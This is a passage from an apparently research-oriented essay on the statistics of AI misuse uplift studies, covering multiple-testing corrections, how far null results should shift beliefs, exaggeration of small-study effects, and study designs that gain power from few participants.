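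The choice of test family strongly affects power. In the biological domain, 49 people wrote plans with the model and 90 wrote them without it. The table gives the approximate power to detect generative uplift of 0.5 standard deviations on one metric.

| Tests corrected for | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None but this one | 0.05 | 80% |
| 20, as a round figure | 0.0025 | 42% |
| 29 (one comparison, biological domain) | 0.0017 | 38% |
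| 58 (both comparisons, biological domain) | 0.0009 | 30% |
| 208 (both comparisons, all domains) | 0.0002 | 20% |

The same metric also had to pass the revisionist test. If that test had 60% power and the two results were independent, the 42% would fall to 25%. Both comparisons use the first-day plans of the people who came back, so the results are not fully independent, and the true figure would lie between 25% and 42%.

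Requiring a minimum observed uplift can make the rule stricter still. If the true uplift is exactly 10% of the scale, the observed uplift will fall below 10% about half the time, however many people take part. In this example, though, the correction may already require a larger gap. With a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale and a correction for 20 tests, the observed gap has to be about 10.7 points to be significant.

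One part of the rule makes null results less likely, since any single metric could trigger a finding. The study would have many chances to detect help from a model that improved plans at every stage, but few to detect substantial help with only one stage, even if that stage was the one holding novices back.

The rule Gupta and colleagues use gives them confidence that any uplift they report is not statistical noise, but it may be stricter than they need. If the model had no effect, a given metric would favour it significantly in both comparisons only about 0.2% of the time, even with no correction, assuming a correlation of about 0.5 between a person's two plans. Across 29 metrics, the chance of a false alarm would be no more than about 5%. The Bonferroni correction adds further protection against the same error. It is more useful when the model really helps in one comparison but not the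 other, because a single false positive could then make both comparisons significant.

Requiring both results also changes what counts as uplift. A model might help people write a plan from scratch but do little for those who already have one. Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain, so the two results can differ in practice. Under their rule, a large generative uplift with no revisionist uplift is not material, even though a novice with a chatbot could use it from the start.

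After the radiological finding, Amazon trained the model further and updated its content filters. In follow-up testing under the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. But this is a null result from a strict rule. If the rule has a 42% chance of detecting a real uplift, an unchanged model would pass the retest 58% of the time. An interval for the remaining uplift would be better evidence that the fixes worked.

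### A significance level of 0.005

*Principles and Guidelines*, presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2026, recommends a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, which would apply even to a study with one outcome. The recommendation follows a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues to redefine statistical significance across the sciences.

The argument for a stricter significance level is that early studies set precedents in a young field, researchers have many choices in how they analyse their data, and the results inform important decisions about deployment. Suppose researchers test 100 claims, ten of which are true, and every study has 80% power. At the 5% level, they would get eight correct findings and four or five false ones. At the 0.5% level, with power still at 80%, they would get eight correct findings and usually no more than one false one.

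This calculation holds power at 80%, which requires much larger studies at the stricter threshold. The guidelines tell researchers to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when they have no better information. Detecting an effect of 0.4 with 80% power takes about 166 people per arm at the 0.5% level, compared with 98 at the 5% level. Detecting 0.3 takes 296 instead of 174. If a team can recruit only 25 people per arm, its power to detect 0.4 would fall from about 28% to 7%.

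The guidelines allow less strict thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. Small safety studies of new models usually qualify for neither exception.

For most claims about AI, a strict significance threshold makes sense because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a benefit. In a study of dangerous capabilities, however, a significant result is a warning, and a stricter threshold makes that warning less likely. A developer could follow the advice on significance, run a small study and get a null result almost regardless of what the model can do. When missing a real effect is more dangerous than a false positive, a significance level of 5% or even higher may be more sensible.

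The guidelines partly guard against this. They recommend that researchers treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence and use labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of "significant" and "nonsignificant". They also warn against reading a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect and suggest equivalence tests for researchers who expect a small effect.

In an equivalence or non-inferiority test, a strict threshold makes it harder to declare a model safe, rather than harder to raise an alarm. "This model provides no material uplift" is also a new claim about AI, so a developer who makes it could be held to the same 0.5% level. Suppose the margin is 20 percentage points, 20% of the control arm succeeds and the chatbot has no effect. At the 0.5% level, ruling out an uplift as large as the margin would take about 94 people per arm instead of 50.

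### Ways to keep the power

The simplest remedy is to choose one primary endpoint in advance, test it at the full significance level, and treat the other outcomes as secondary. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this approach. The risk is choosing a poor primary endpoint. The Active Site trial's single endpoint needed no correction, but so few people reached it that the test still had little power.

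The guidelines also allow a composite score, which is a weighted average of several outcomes, if researchers justify and register the weights beforehand. Averaging cancels some of the noise in the individual scores. Suppose an expert cohort like OpenAI's has 25 people per arm and five tasks, GPT-4 raises the average score on every task by 0.5 standard deviations, and scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. The average of the five scores has 66% of the standard deviation of a single task's score, so the effect on the average is 0.75 standard deviations.

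A one-sided test of the average across tasks has about 84% power. With a Bonferroni correction for five tests, the test of each task has only about 27% power, and the chance that at least one of them reaches significance is about two in three.

But averaging can also hide an effect. If GPT-4 helps with only one of the five tasks, the test of the average has about 13% power, compared with 27% for testing that task separately with the correction. Researchers therefore have to decide which pattern they expect. They can also test the average first, at the full 5% level, and test the separate tasks, with a correction, only if the average is significant.

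A hierarchical model, like the one Hong and colleagues fitted to Active Site's five tasks, compromises between averaging tasks and testing them separately. It pulls the noisier estimates towards the average, which makes extreme results less common without a separate correction. Researchers can avoid the main weakness of Active Site's version by specifying the model before they collect data.

Researchers who need many tests can use several corrections that are less conservative than Bonferroni's. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's correction and never produces fewer significant results. But its first step is identical to Bonferroni's, so it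 cannot help when no result passes that correction. If OpenAI had used Holm's method on the same set of tests, every result would still have been null.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of having any at all. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.012, 0.018, 0.025, 0.030 and 0.20. The Bonferroni and Holm methods both give no significant results, because the smallest p-value is above 0.01. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It then counts the largest p-value that meets its limit, and all the smaller ones, as significant. Here the largest is 0.030, which is below its limit of 0.04, so four results are significant. One false lead among several real ones may be acceptable in a study meant to flag stages that need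 a closer look.

A permutation correction accounts for how closely the outcomes are related. Researchers shuffle the participants' arm labels thousands of times, run every test after each shuffle and record the smallest p-value. A result from the unshuffled data counts as significant if its p-value is lower than 95% of those minimums. When outcomes rise and fall together, as accuracy and completeness probably do, this threshold is more lenient than Bonferroni's, and the study still has no more than about a 5% chance of any false positive if the chatbot has no effect.

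## How far a null result should change an estimate

Most small uplift studies return null results whether or not the chatbot helps, so a single null result should change a reader's estimate only a little. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot doubles novices' success rate and a 50% chance that it has no effect. If the doubling is real, a study returns a null result with a probability of one minus its power. If there is no effect, the probability is one minus alpha, the significance level. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a null result:

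likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − alpha)

After a null result, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a doubling, relative to no effect, by the probability of a null result if there is a doubling divided by its probability if there is no effect. For a study with 28% power to detect a doubling, this ratio is 0.72/0.95, or 0.76, which lowers the probability of a doubling from 50% to 43%. With 90% power, the ratio is 0.10/0.95, or 0.11, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 10%.

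A significant result from the weaker study would change the estimate more than a null result would. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) measures the strength of a significant result by dividing power by alpha. With 28% power and an alpha of 0.05, this gives 5.6, which would raise the probability of an effect from 50% to 85%. So a small study usually lowers that probability slightly and occasionally raises it a lot.

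### The answer depends on the size of the effect

Power depends on effect size, so the same null result can be strong evidence against a large effect and almost no evidence against a small one. The table applies the formula to the invented study, which has 20 people per arm and a 20% control success rate. The study uses Fisher's exact test, which gives a null result 98% of the time if the chatbot has no effect. Each row starts from even odds between one effect size and no effect.

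| True effect of the chatbot | Chance of a null result | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (20% to 30%) | 94% | 0.96 | 49% |
| Twofold (20% to 40%) | 81% | 0.83 | 45% |
| Threefold (20% to 60%) | 35% | 0.36 | 26% |
| Fourfold (20% to 80%) | 4% | 0.04 | 4% |
| Fivefold (20% to 100%) | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The null result is good reason to stop worrying that the chatbot would make nearly everyone succeed, but it is almost no evidence against a 1.5-fold increase in the success rate.

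Most people believe a range of effects is possible. To update such beliefs after a null result, Abadie (2018), in *On Statistical Non-Significance*, multiplies the prior probability of each effect size by the chance that it would produce a null result, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a reader assigns a 20% probability to no effect and 20% to each of the 1.5-fold, twofold, threefold and fourfold effects. After a null result, the probability of at least a doubling falls from 60% to 38%, mostly because the two largest effects have become unlikely. The probability of no effect rises only from 20% to 31%.

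Abadie's main argument is that null results are often more informative than significant ones. He mainly has in mind large economic datasets, where almost any real effect would be significant. A null result there is surprising, and surprising evidence changes beliefs the most. Nearly everyone should expect a null result in a study of 40 novices, so it should change their estimates less.

### Why the counts are better than the verdict

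These calculations use only the fact that the result was not significant. The actual counts contain more information and can even move the estimate in the opposite direction.

In the invented study, 11 people succeeded, seven of them in the chatbot arm. If the chatbot has no effect, random assignment produces exactly that split 16% of the time. If the chatbot raises the odds of success by as much as a doubling of the success rate from 20% to 40% would, the chance of that split is 27%. The data are therefore about 1.7 times as likely under a doubling as under no effect, so a reader who gave each a 50% chance should raise the probability of a doubling to 62%. A reader who heard only "no significant difference" would have lowered it to 45%.

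If four people had succeeded in each arm, the ratio would be 0.46 and the belief would fall to 32%. Both results are null, but they should shift a reader's belief in opposite directions. Bayarri and colleagues therefore recommend using the ratio based on power and alpha to describe a planned study, and a ratio based on the data once they have been collected.

That second ratio, called a Bayes factor, is the probability of the observed data under a theory divided by their probability under no effect. If the theory allows a range of effects, the first probability is an average over them, weighted by how plausible each effect is under the theory. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, follows a convention from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A Bayes factor above 3 is substantial evidence for the theory, one below 1/3 is substantial evidence for no effect,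 and anything in between means the data do not distinguish the two well.

Equal results in both groups can be weak evidence of no effect. In one of Dienes's examples, a theory predicts a difference of up to 20 percentage points, and the standard error is 10 points. An observed difference of zero gives a Bayes factor of 0.60, and a difference of five points in the wrong direction gives 0.43. Both are inconclusive. Halving the standard error to five points would reduce the second Bayes factor to 0.16.

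The main difficulty is deciding which effects the theory predicts. In RAND's red-team study, the chatbot cells scored 0.22 points below the internet-only cells, with a standard error of about 0.46. The table shows how much the predicted effects matter by giving approximate Bayes factors for this result under three theories, each of which predicts a range of equally plausible improvements.

| Improvement the theory allows | Bayes factor |
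|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 points | 0.66 |
| 0 to 1 point | 0.41 |
| 0 to 3.5 points | 0.12 |

An improvement of 3.5 points would have made the average internet-only plan satisfactory. The theory that allows an improvement of this size fits poorly because the data contradict the large improvements that make up most of its range. The data do not rule out the theories that predict smaller improvements. An analyst who wanted a reassuring answer could therefore test an extreme claim about chatbots and report substantial evidence of no effect. Researchers can prevent this by stating the range in advance or by showing how the answer changes across several reasonable ranges.

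Bayes factors often show that published null results are inconclusive. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* calculated them for 55 non-significant findings from 12 studies. Of these, 11 gave substantial evidence of no effect, 42 were inconclusive, and two gave substantial evidence that the treatment worked. Among the inconclusive findings, 26 favoured an effect over no effect.

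### Several null results together

If studies are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three null results from studies with 28% power have a combined ratio of 0.76³, or 0.44, which lowers a 50% belief that the chatbot doubles success to about 30%.

Null results do not cancel significant ones one for one. Dienes imagines 100 studies of meditation for depression, of which 50 are significant. If meditation did nothing, only about five would have been significant, so the results together favour an effect. The same reasoning applies to smaller collections. If ten uplift studies each have 28% power, and two are significant and eight are null, the combined likelihood ratio is 5.6² × 0.76⁸, or about 3.4 in favour of a doubling.

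Counting null results also ignores how many successes each study recorded. Three studies that each found seven successes out of 20 against four out of 20 would count as three null results, and so would three that each found four against four. But the first set would raise a 50% belief in a doubling to 82%, while the second would lower it to 9%. A meta-analysis keeps this information because it combines the studies' estimates. Five studies with seven successes against four would total 35 out of 100 against 20 out of 100, a significant difference with a p-value of about 0.03.

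Pooling studies works only if they estimate roughly the same effect. In the computer-based experiment by Zhang and colleagues, ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 people with science backgrounds did coding tasks, typically one each. Active Site's participants handled cells and DNA in a laboratory. An average of these results would not describe any particular task. A hierarchical model could allow for the differences, but a few studies would provide little information about how much effects vary from task to task.

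Unpublished studies could also bias a pooled estimate. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, nine were published, four were under review and three were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns. In most fields, null results are the most likely to go unpublished. In this field, positive results could be the ones withheld, because a study that finds dangerous uplift has the clearest security reason for secrecy. Nobody outside these projects can tell which kind is missing, so an estimate pooled from public studies could be too high or too low.

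### Significant results from small studies

Small studies also mislead when they reach significance. They overstate the true gap, because only large observed gaps count as significant. If the true gap in the invented study is 20 points, repeats of the study that reach significance will show an average gap of about 40 points.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 with 80% power, but it becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. With less than about 10% power, significant results are also fairly likely to have the wrong sign, so a chatbot that helps people could appear to hinder them. To check a published result, they recommend assuming a plausible effect size from outside evidence and calculating how much a study of that design would exaggerate it. The study's own estimate is unsuitable because it may already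 be exaggerated.

"Beyond Power Calculations" examines a survey of 2,972 people which suggested that the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. Other research suggested that any real difference was well under one point. Even if it were a full point, statistically significant results from a survey of that size would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. A sample of thousands can therefore be too small to measure a very small effect reliably.

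*Power failure* (2013) found that average power in neuroscience was very low and warned that low power leads to overestimated effects. *Power-up*, a reanalysis of the same studies, gives the original estimate of median power as 21%. At 21% power, a statistically significant result exaggerates the true effect by a factor of about 2.2 on average.

Small studies that find a significant effect can overstate its size. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* repeatedly drew smaller samples from a larger group of patients and measured how well brain damage predicted their difficulties. About 37% of samples of 30 gave significant results, and in those samples the damage explained 26% of the variation on average. In samples of 360, it explained 11%.

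A small sample produces more noise, which can carry a result past the significance threshold. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains that this is why people are wrong when they sometimes find a significant result more impressive in a small study, on the reasoning that an effect must be strong to show up there at all. By Bayarri and colleagues' measure, a significant result favours an effect by 5.6 to 1 with 28% power and by 16 to 1 with 80% power. If the p-value is exactly 0.05, they calculate that the data can favour an effect by at most about 2.5 to 1 under reasonable assumptions.

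If the true uplift is moderate, most small studies could find no significant effect while a few report large ones. Readers might conclude that the findings conflict, or that the large effects come from an unusually dangerous model, even though every study was measuring the same uplift.

### Why even a large study can miss uplift

These calculations assume that the study would measure the uplift correctly if it had enough participants. In interviews in July and August 2025, researchers told Paskov and colleagues several reasons why it might not. Seven of the 16 studies covered in the interviews looked at worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the problems the interviewees raised may not be typical of companies' internal studies.

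A study may find no uplift because its participants didn't use the chatbot well. The interviewee from the AI company expected little uplift among complete novices who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. Active Site's participants had four hours of training. During the trial, participants in the chatbot arm became less convinced that chatbots were helping, while those in the control arm became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them. Both arms rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues think the chatbots were less useful because participants had difficulty getting accurate, task-specific answers.

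Researchers can also usually test only one or two of the many routes an attacker could take. An interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Suppose any uplift is limited to one route in five, and researchers pick a route at random. Even a study with perfect power would miss the uplift 80% of the time, so a null result would lower a 50% belief in uplift only to about 44%.

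AI can also help the control arm, which reduces the measured effect. Participants who share a classroom or laboratory may exchange advice, so a control participant can benefit from a chatbot without using one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that people increasingly use AI to produce online content, which control participants may read.

The model may change during the study. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. The team no longer had access to the earlier version. Active Site deliberately changed the set of models during its trial, giving participants GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The trial therefore measured the effect of a changing set of models, mostly older ones.

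Both models and users continue to improve after a study ends. An interviewee distinguished between how well people can use AI for a task today and how well they could use a newly released model after several more years of practice. Safety decisions often depend on that later ability, but a trial measures ability at the time of the study.

Repeated studies can miss a gradual change if the control arm also improves, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose 5% of people succeed with a search engine and 10% with a chatbot. A few years later, AI features built into search raise the control rate to 12%, and 15% succeed with the latest chatbot. The measured relative uplift has fallen from 100% to 25%, even though the share of people who can do the task with search alone has more than doubled.

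More participants do not fix any of these problems, so they limit how reassuring a null result can be. Let h be the probability that, if the uplift is real, some feature of the study would hide it completely. The likelihood ratio becomes

h + (1 − h) × (1 − power) / (1 − alpha)

With 90% power and h = 0.3, this is 0.37, and a 50% belief in a doubling falls to 27% instead of 10%. The belief cannot fall below 23%, however large the study is.

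The same limit applies to a series of studies that share a flaw. If there is a 30% chance that the same flaw hides the uplift in all of them, null results from three studies with 90% power still leave the belief at about 23%. If each study has a separate 30% chance of hiding the uplift, the three null results reduce it to about 5%. This is a good argument for Paskov and colleagues' recommendation that policymakers rely on several studies with complementary designs. Results from a laboratory trial with novices and a planning exercise with skilled users are hard to pool, but the two studies are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

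### Why a trial may overstate uplift

Some features of a trial make uplift look larger than it would be in practice. Active Site switched off the models' safety classifiers and trained everyone to use chatbots, though only the treatment arm could use them in the trial. These choices suit a study of what a determined person could do, but they probably exaggerate the benefit to an ordinary user of the public product.

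The trial also blocked every known AI tool in the control arm, including the summaries in search results, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. Outside the trial, someone without the newest models could ask a forum or use an older chatbot. The comparison may therefore overstate what the newest models add to the tools people already have.

Participants know whether they have a chatbot, which creates another possible bias. Those who have one may expect to do well and keep trying longer, while those without one may be discouraged. Paskov and colleagues note that whether this counts as a bias depends on the question. It does if the study is meant to isolate what the model can do, but confidence is also part of how people really use AI.

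Other simplifications helped both arms. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, made some tasks easier than their real counterparts, and never asked participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. This raises the absolute success rates but may not change the ratio between them. Suppose chatbots raise success from 5% to 10% in a supplied laboratory, but only one novice in ten could equip a laboratory, with or without a chatbot. Across all novices, success would rise from 0.5% to 1%. The gain falls from five percentage points to half a point, but the chatbot still doubles the success rate. If chatbots also helped people find equipment or plan the whole project, the trial would not have measured that benefit and would have understated the ratio.

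## How to get more information from few participants

The width of a confidence interval depends on how much people's results vary as well as on how many people take part. A team that can recruit only 40 participants can therefore learn more from them, for example by measuring performance more finely or giving each person more to do. The team has to make most of these choices before recruitment starts, and each one can distort the results.

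### Scoring the work

Recording only success or failure loses information, since someone who nearly finished counts the same as someone who never started. For example, suppose performance is a normally distributed score, success means scoring above a fixed threshold, and a chatbot raises everyone's score by 0.5 standard deviations. The table shows roughly how many people a study needs to detect this effect with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test.

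| What researchers record | Control arm | Treatment arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a very hard task | 5% | 13% | 216 |
| Success on a hard task | 20% | 37% | 114 |
| Success on a middling task | 50% | 69% | 102 |
| Success on an easy task | 80% | 91% | 160 |
| Success on a very easy task | 95% | 98% | 432 |
| The score itself | average | average + 0.5 SD | 63 |

Counting completed steps recovers most of the information lost by recording only success or failure. Under the same assumptions, a scale of five well-spaced steps keeps about 92% of the information in the full score, while success or failure keeps 64% at best. For questions with several correct options, Zhang and colleagues counted how many options a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right set, so a nearly correct answer earned some credit.

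A graded score can rise for reasons unrelated to danger. In the same study, people with access to models wrote responses about 38 words longer on average, and a grader who favours long answers would record some uplift from length alone. Similarly, a chatbot that helps people through the first three of five steps but never through the last will raise the average number of steps completed without enabling anyone new to finish. Researchers can use the graded score as the primary endpoint and also report how many people completed the whole task.

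### Piloting the difficulty

If the outcome has to be success or failure, the number of participants needed depends on the task's difficulty, as the table shows. A task that 5% of the control arm completes needs about twice as many people as one that half of them complete, and a very easy task needs even more. A pilot can identify tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy.

Researchers should choose tasks based on how well people do them without the chatbot. If they instead keep the tasks where the chatbot seemed to help most in the pilot, they will select partly for luck and partly for the model's strengths, and the main study will overstate the uplift on tasks in general.

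Using easier tasks also changes what a study measures. The step that almost nobody completes may be the one that stops real attackers, and a study that drops it can't show whether AI helps people past it. On one of Zhang and colleagues' three coding tasks, nobody in either arm scored above zero. That result is useful evidence about what novices could do with those models, but it adds nothing to an estimate of how much the models helped. A sensible compromise is to measure uplift mainly on tasks of medium difficulty and keep the step that few people complete as a secondary outcome.

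### Adjusting for skill

Some participants would do well with or without a chatbot. If researchers measure skill before random assignment, they can remove the variation in final scores that skill predicts. If the baseline measure and the final score have a correlation of r, the variance and the number of people needed both fall by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number needed by only 9%, while a correlation of 0.6 reduces it by 36%, so a study that needed 63 people per arm would need about 41.

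The saving is smaller for success-or-failure outcomes. If 20% of people succeed, a baseline measure that correlates 0.6 with the underlying score correlates only about 0.42 with success, which reduces the required sample size by 18%.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, applied this method to tasks instead of people. They timed programmers on real tasks with and without AI. Before random assignment, each programmer forecast how long every task would take. These forecasts had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, and the researchers used them in the regression

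log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 if not. The effect of AI on time is e^β − 1.

A simple comparison of averages shows that tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the regression, which adjusts for the forecasts, gives an increase of 19%. The tasks assigned to AI happened to be harder, and were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

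Researchers must take a baseline measure before random assignment, because a chatbot could affect anything measured later. They should also state in advance which measure they will use, since trying several and keeping the most favourable result can produce false positives. For dangerous subjects, a test of general laboratory or research skill may be safer than a practice version of the real task, which would also teach participants how to do it.

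### Several tasks per person

A single task is a noisy measure of what someone can do. People get lucky, misread instructions or happen to know the topic, and averaging over several tasks reduces this noise. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, separate the two sources of variation with the formula

variance of a person's average = σ_b² + σ_w²/k

where σ_b is the standard deviation between people, σ_w is the standard deviation between one person's results on different tasks, and k is the number of tasks each person does. Extra tasks shrink only the second term.

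The figures below show the minimum detectable effect with 20 people per arm, in standard deviations of a single task's score, if the two sources contribute equally to that score's variance. They are based on the normal approximation, so the first is slightly lower than the 0.91 that a t-test would give.

| Tasks per person | Minimum detectable effect | Equivalent number of people per arm doing one task |
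|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 36 |
| Unlimited | 0.63 | 40 |

Adding a second task narrows the confidence interval more than the next eight tasks combined, and there is little left to gain after about five. One person's results are correlated, as teammates' results are, so the 200 answers in each arm of the ten-task study contain only as much information as 36 independent ones. Analyzing them as if they came from 200 people would make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

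Adjusting for baseline skill works well with repeated tasks, because it can remove some of the variation between people, which extra tasks do not reduce. If baseline skill explained half of that variation, the minimum detectable effect with ten tasks would fall from 0.66 to about 0.49.

The number of tasks worth giving each participant depends on how much one person's results vary from task to task. In all eight psychology and neuroscience datasets that Baker and colleagues reanalysed, results varied more within people than between them. In a reaction-time experiment, the standard deviation was 151 milliseconds within people and 41 milliseconds between them. Eight people doing more than 50 trials each gave about the same power as more than 20 people doing fewer than ten each. Uplift tasks can take hours, though, so participants can't do 50 in a day, and skill at these tasks may differ more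 between people than reaction times do.

The best number of tasks per person also depends on cost. If recruiting and training a person costs C and each additional task costs c, the cheapest design for a given precision has about √(C/c) × σ_w/σ_b tasks per person, where σ_w and σ_b are the standard deviations within and between people. If the two standard deviations are equal and C is nine times c, that is three tasks per person.

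Participants' behaviour may also change during a study. Baker and colleagues describe a gambling experiment in which participants chose from bad decks of cards for about the first 20 trials and later learned to prefer the good ones. When the researchers analysed the trials in order, the early losses cancelled the later gains, and power fell almost to zero at around 60 trials before rising again. An uplift study could miss an effect in the same way if participants tire, or if the chatbot helps only until the control arm catches up.

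Adding participants can't make up for having too few tasks. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that, to generalise beyond the tasks in an experiment, analysts have to treat them as a sample of the tasks that could have been chosen. Suppose a chatbot's benefit varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the study uses five tasks. The standard error of the average benefit for tasks of that kind is then at least 0.4/√5, or about 0.18, however many people take part, so the minimum detectable effect can't fall below about 0.5.

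### With and without AI

The largest gain comes from having each person work both with and without AI, because comparing each person's results in the two conditions cancels out lasting differences in ability between people.

If the same 40 people each do five of their ten tasks with AI and five without, the variance of one person's difference is 2σ_w²/5, or 0.2. Averaging over 40 people gives a standard error of √(0.2/40), or 0.07, and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. With separate arms, the same people doing the same number of tasks would give a minimum detectable effect of 0.66. A study with one task per person would need about 400 people in each arm to detect an effect of 0.2.

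That figure assumes that AI helps everyone equally. If its benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of a person's difference becomes

τ² + 2σ_w²/k

where k is now the number of tasks in each condition. With τ = 0.5, the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and no number of extra tasks could bring it below 0.22. Adding people would. The extra term matters when researchers want to generalise to other people. If they only want the average effect for these 40, they can leave it out.

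The 0.2 also assumes that nothing carries over from one condition to the other. A chatbot may teach people something they remember when they work without it. If they kept a quarter of its benefit on every task without AI, the study would underestimate the uplift by a quarter. The study can also overestimate the uplift, since people who know they will soon get the chatbot back may put less effort into the tasks without it. Participants who know each other may also share information about the task, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns.

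Randomising the order of the conditions stops general practice from favouring one of them, but people still carry what they learned in the first condition into the second. In Amazon's study, the group that worked both with and without the model always wrote its plans without it first, so some of the improvement in the revised plans could have come from a second day of work. The design is also poorly suited to an eight-week laboratory project, because participants would already have experience of the work the second time. It works better for short tasks on different topics.

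### One-sided tests

A one-sided test, like the one in the Active Site trial, can detect an effect in only one direction. At the 5% level, it reduces the number of people needed by about 21%, from 63 to 50 per arm for an effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

A one-sided test gains power by accepting more false positives in the direction of interest, 5% instead of 2.5%. This is often reasonable in a misuse study, where missing real uplift is the worse error. But researchers have to choose the direction before seeing the data. If they choose whichever direction looks promising afterward, their false-positive rate is 10%.

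A one-sided test can also miss an effect in the opposite direction. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists forecast a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. A researcher who trusted these forecasts might have tested only for time saved. Tasks took longer with AI, so that test would have given a p-value of about 0.99 and a null result. The two-sided 95% interval, from 2% to 39% longer, shows evidence of a slowdown. Researchers who use a one-sided test can make such an effect visible by also publishing the two-sided interval.

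### Planned stopping rules

Researchers can recruit people in batches and stop once the answer is clear, but they can't simply run the usual test after every batch. If a chatbot has no effect, five equally spaced tests at the 5% level will produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time.

A planned stopping rule prevents this by making the tests stricter. With one look halfway through, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common choice in drug trials, stops the study early if the p-value is below about 0.005. Otherwise, the study continues to a final test with a threshold of about 0.048. A study planned to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations then requires at most 64 people per arm, compared with 63 without the early look. If the effect is real, about one study in five stops halfway, which lowers the average to 57 per arm. A rule with a threshold of 0.029 at both looks makes it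 easier to stop early. It requires up to 70 people per arm but averages 54.

These rules save few participants when the chatbot has no effect, because such studies almost always run to the end. Researchers can add a rule for stopping when a significant result has become unlikely, but for a safety question the smaller sample is often not worth the lost precision. Stopping at 32 people per arm with no observed difference would leave an interval of about half a standard deviation either way, which may be far too wide to reassure anyone. A better rule would stop the study with a finding of safety only when the upper end of the interval, widened to allow for repeated looks at the data, falls below the margin.

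Stopping early for uplift can also exaggerate the effect. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, a study stops at 32 people per arm only if the observed difference is at least 0.70 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.5, every study that stops early overestimates it.

Batches also help only if one batch's results arrive before the next batch starts. When everyone works in the laboratory over the same eight weeks, there is no later batch to cancel. METR's Luca Righetti raises the possibility of a "continuous" trial, which would keep recruiting and observing people as companies release new models. Each batch would need its own control participants, because the control arm's performance also changes over time.

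### Ten people and nearly 400 answers

Zhang and colleagues, a team led by SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, combined several of these methods in an experiment with 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks. The ten novices without science backgrounds switched between working with and without models from one task to the next, while the other 47 worked in a single condition. The written and multiple-choice sets for these ten contained 206 questions, and nearly every question went to two of them, which makes about 390 answers, or 39 per person.

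The study found an overall odds ratio of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) and large gains on individual tasks. The average score on a virology troubleshooting test rose from 0.05 to 0.28. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78, a statistically significant gain even though only about 15 people attempted the task.

The interval for accuracy is probably too narrow if the analysis treated repeated answers as independent. The researchers say only that they adjusted "for variability" in that analysis. They describe a model with separate terms for each person and each question, but they used it for qualities of the written responses, such as length and expressed confidence.

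The basic finding would probably still hold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits odds ratios, the interval would have to be about three times as wide before it included an odds ratio of 1, meaning no effect. If it should be twice as wide, it would run from about 1.6 to 11, which would still show uplift but leave its size very uncertain.

Ten people also give little information about how much the benefit varies between users. By the formula for paired conditions, if AI helped everyone equally, a study of ten people doing 20 tasks with AI and 20 without could detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, as could a study of 40 people doing five with and five without. If the benefit varied between users with a standard deviation of 0.5, the smallest effect a study could reliably detect would rise to about 0.5 with the ten people and 0.3 with the 40.

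Another reason for caution is that the ten participants switched conditions in a fixed pattern instead of at random, so they could predict when they would next have a model. Most of those doing the written tasks were in-person staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The team argues that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist without a model. Participants could stop when they felt they were making no progress, so part of the uplift may reflect a greater willingness to continue when they had a model.

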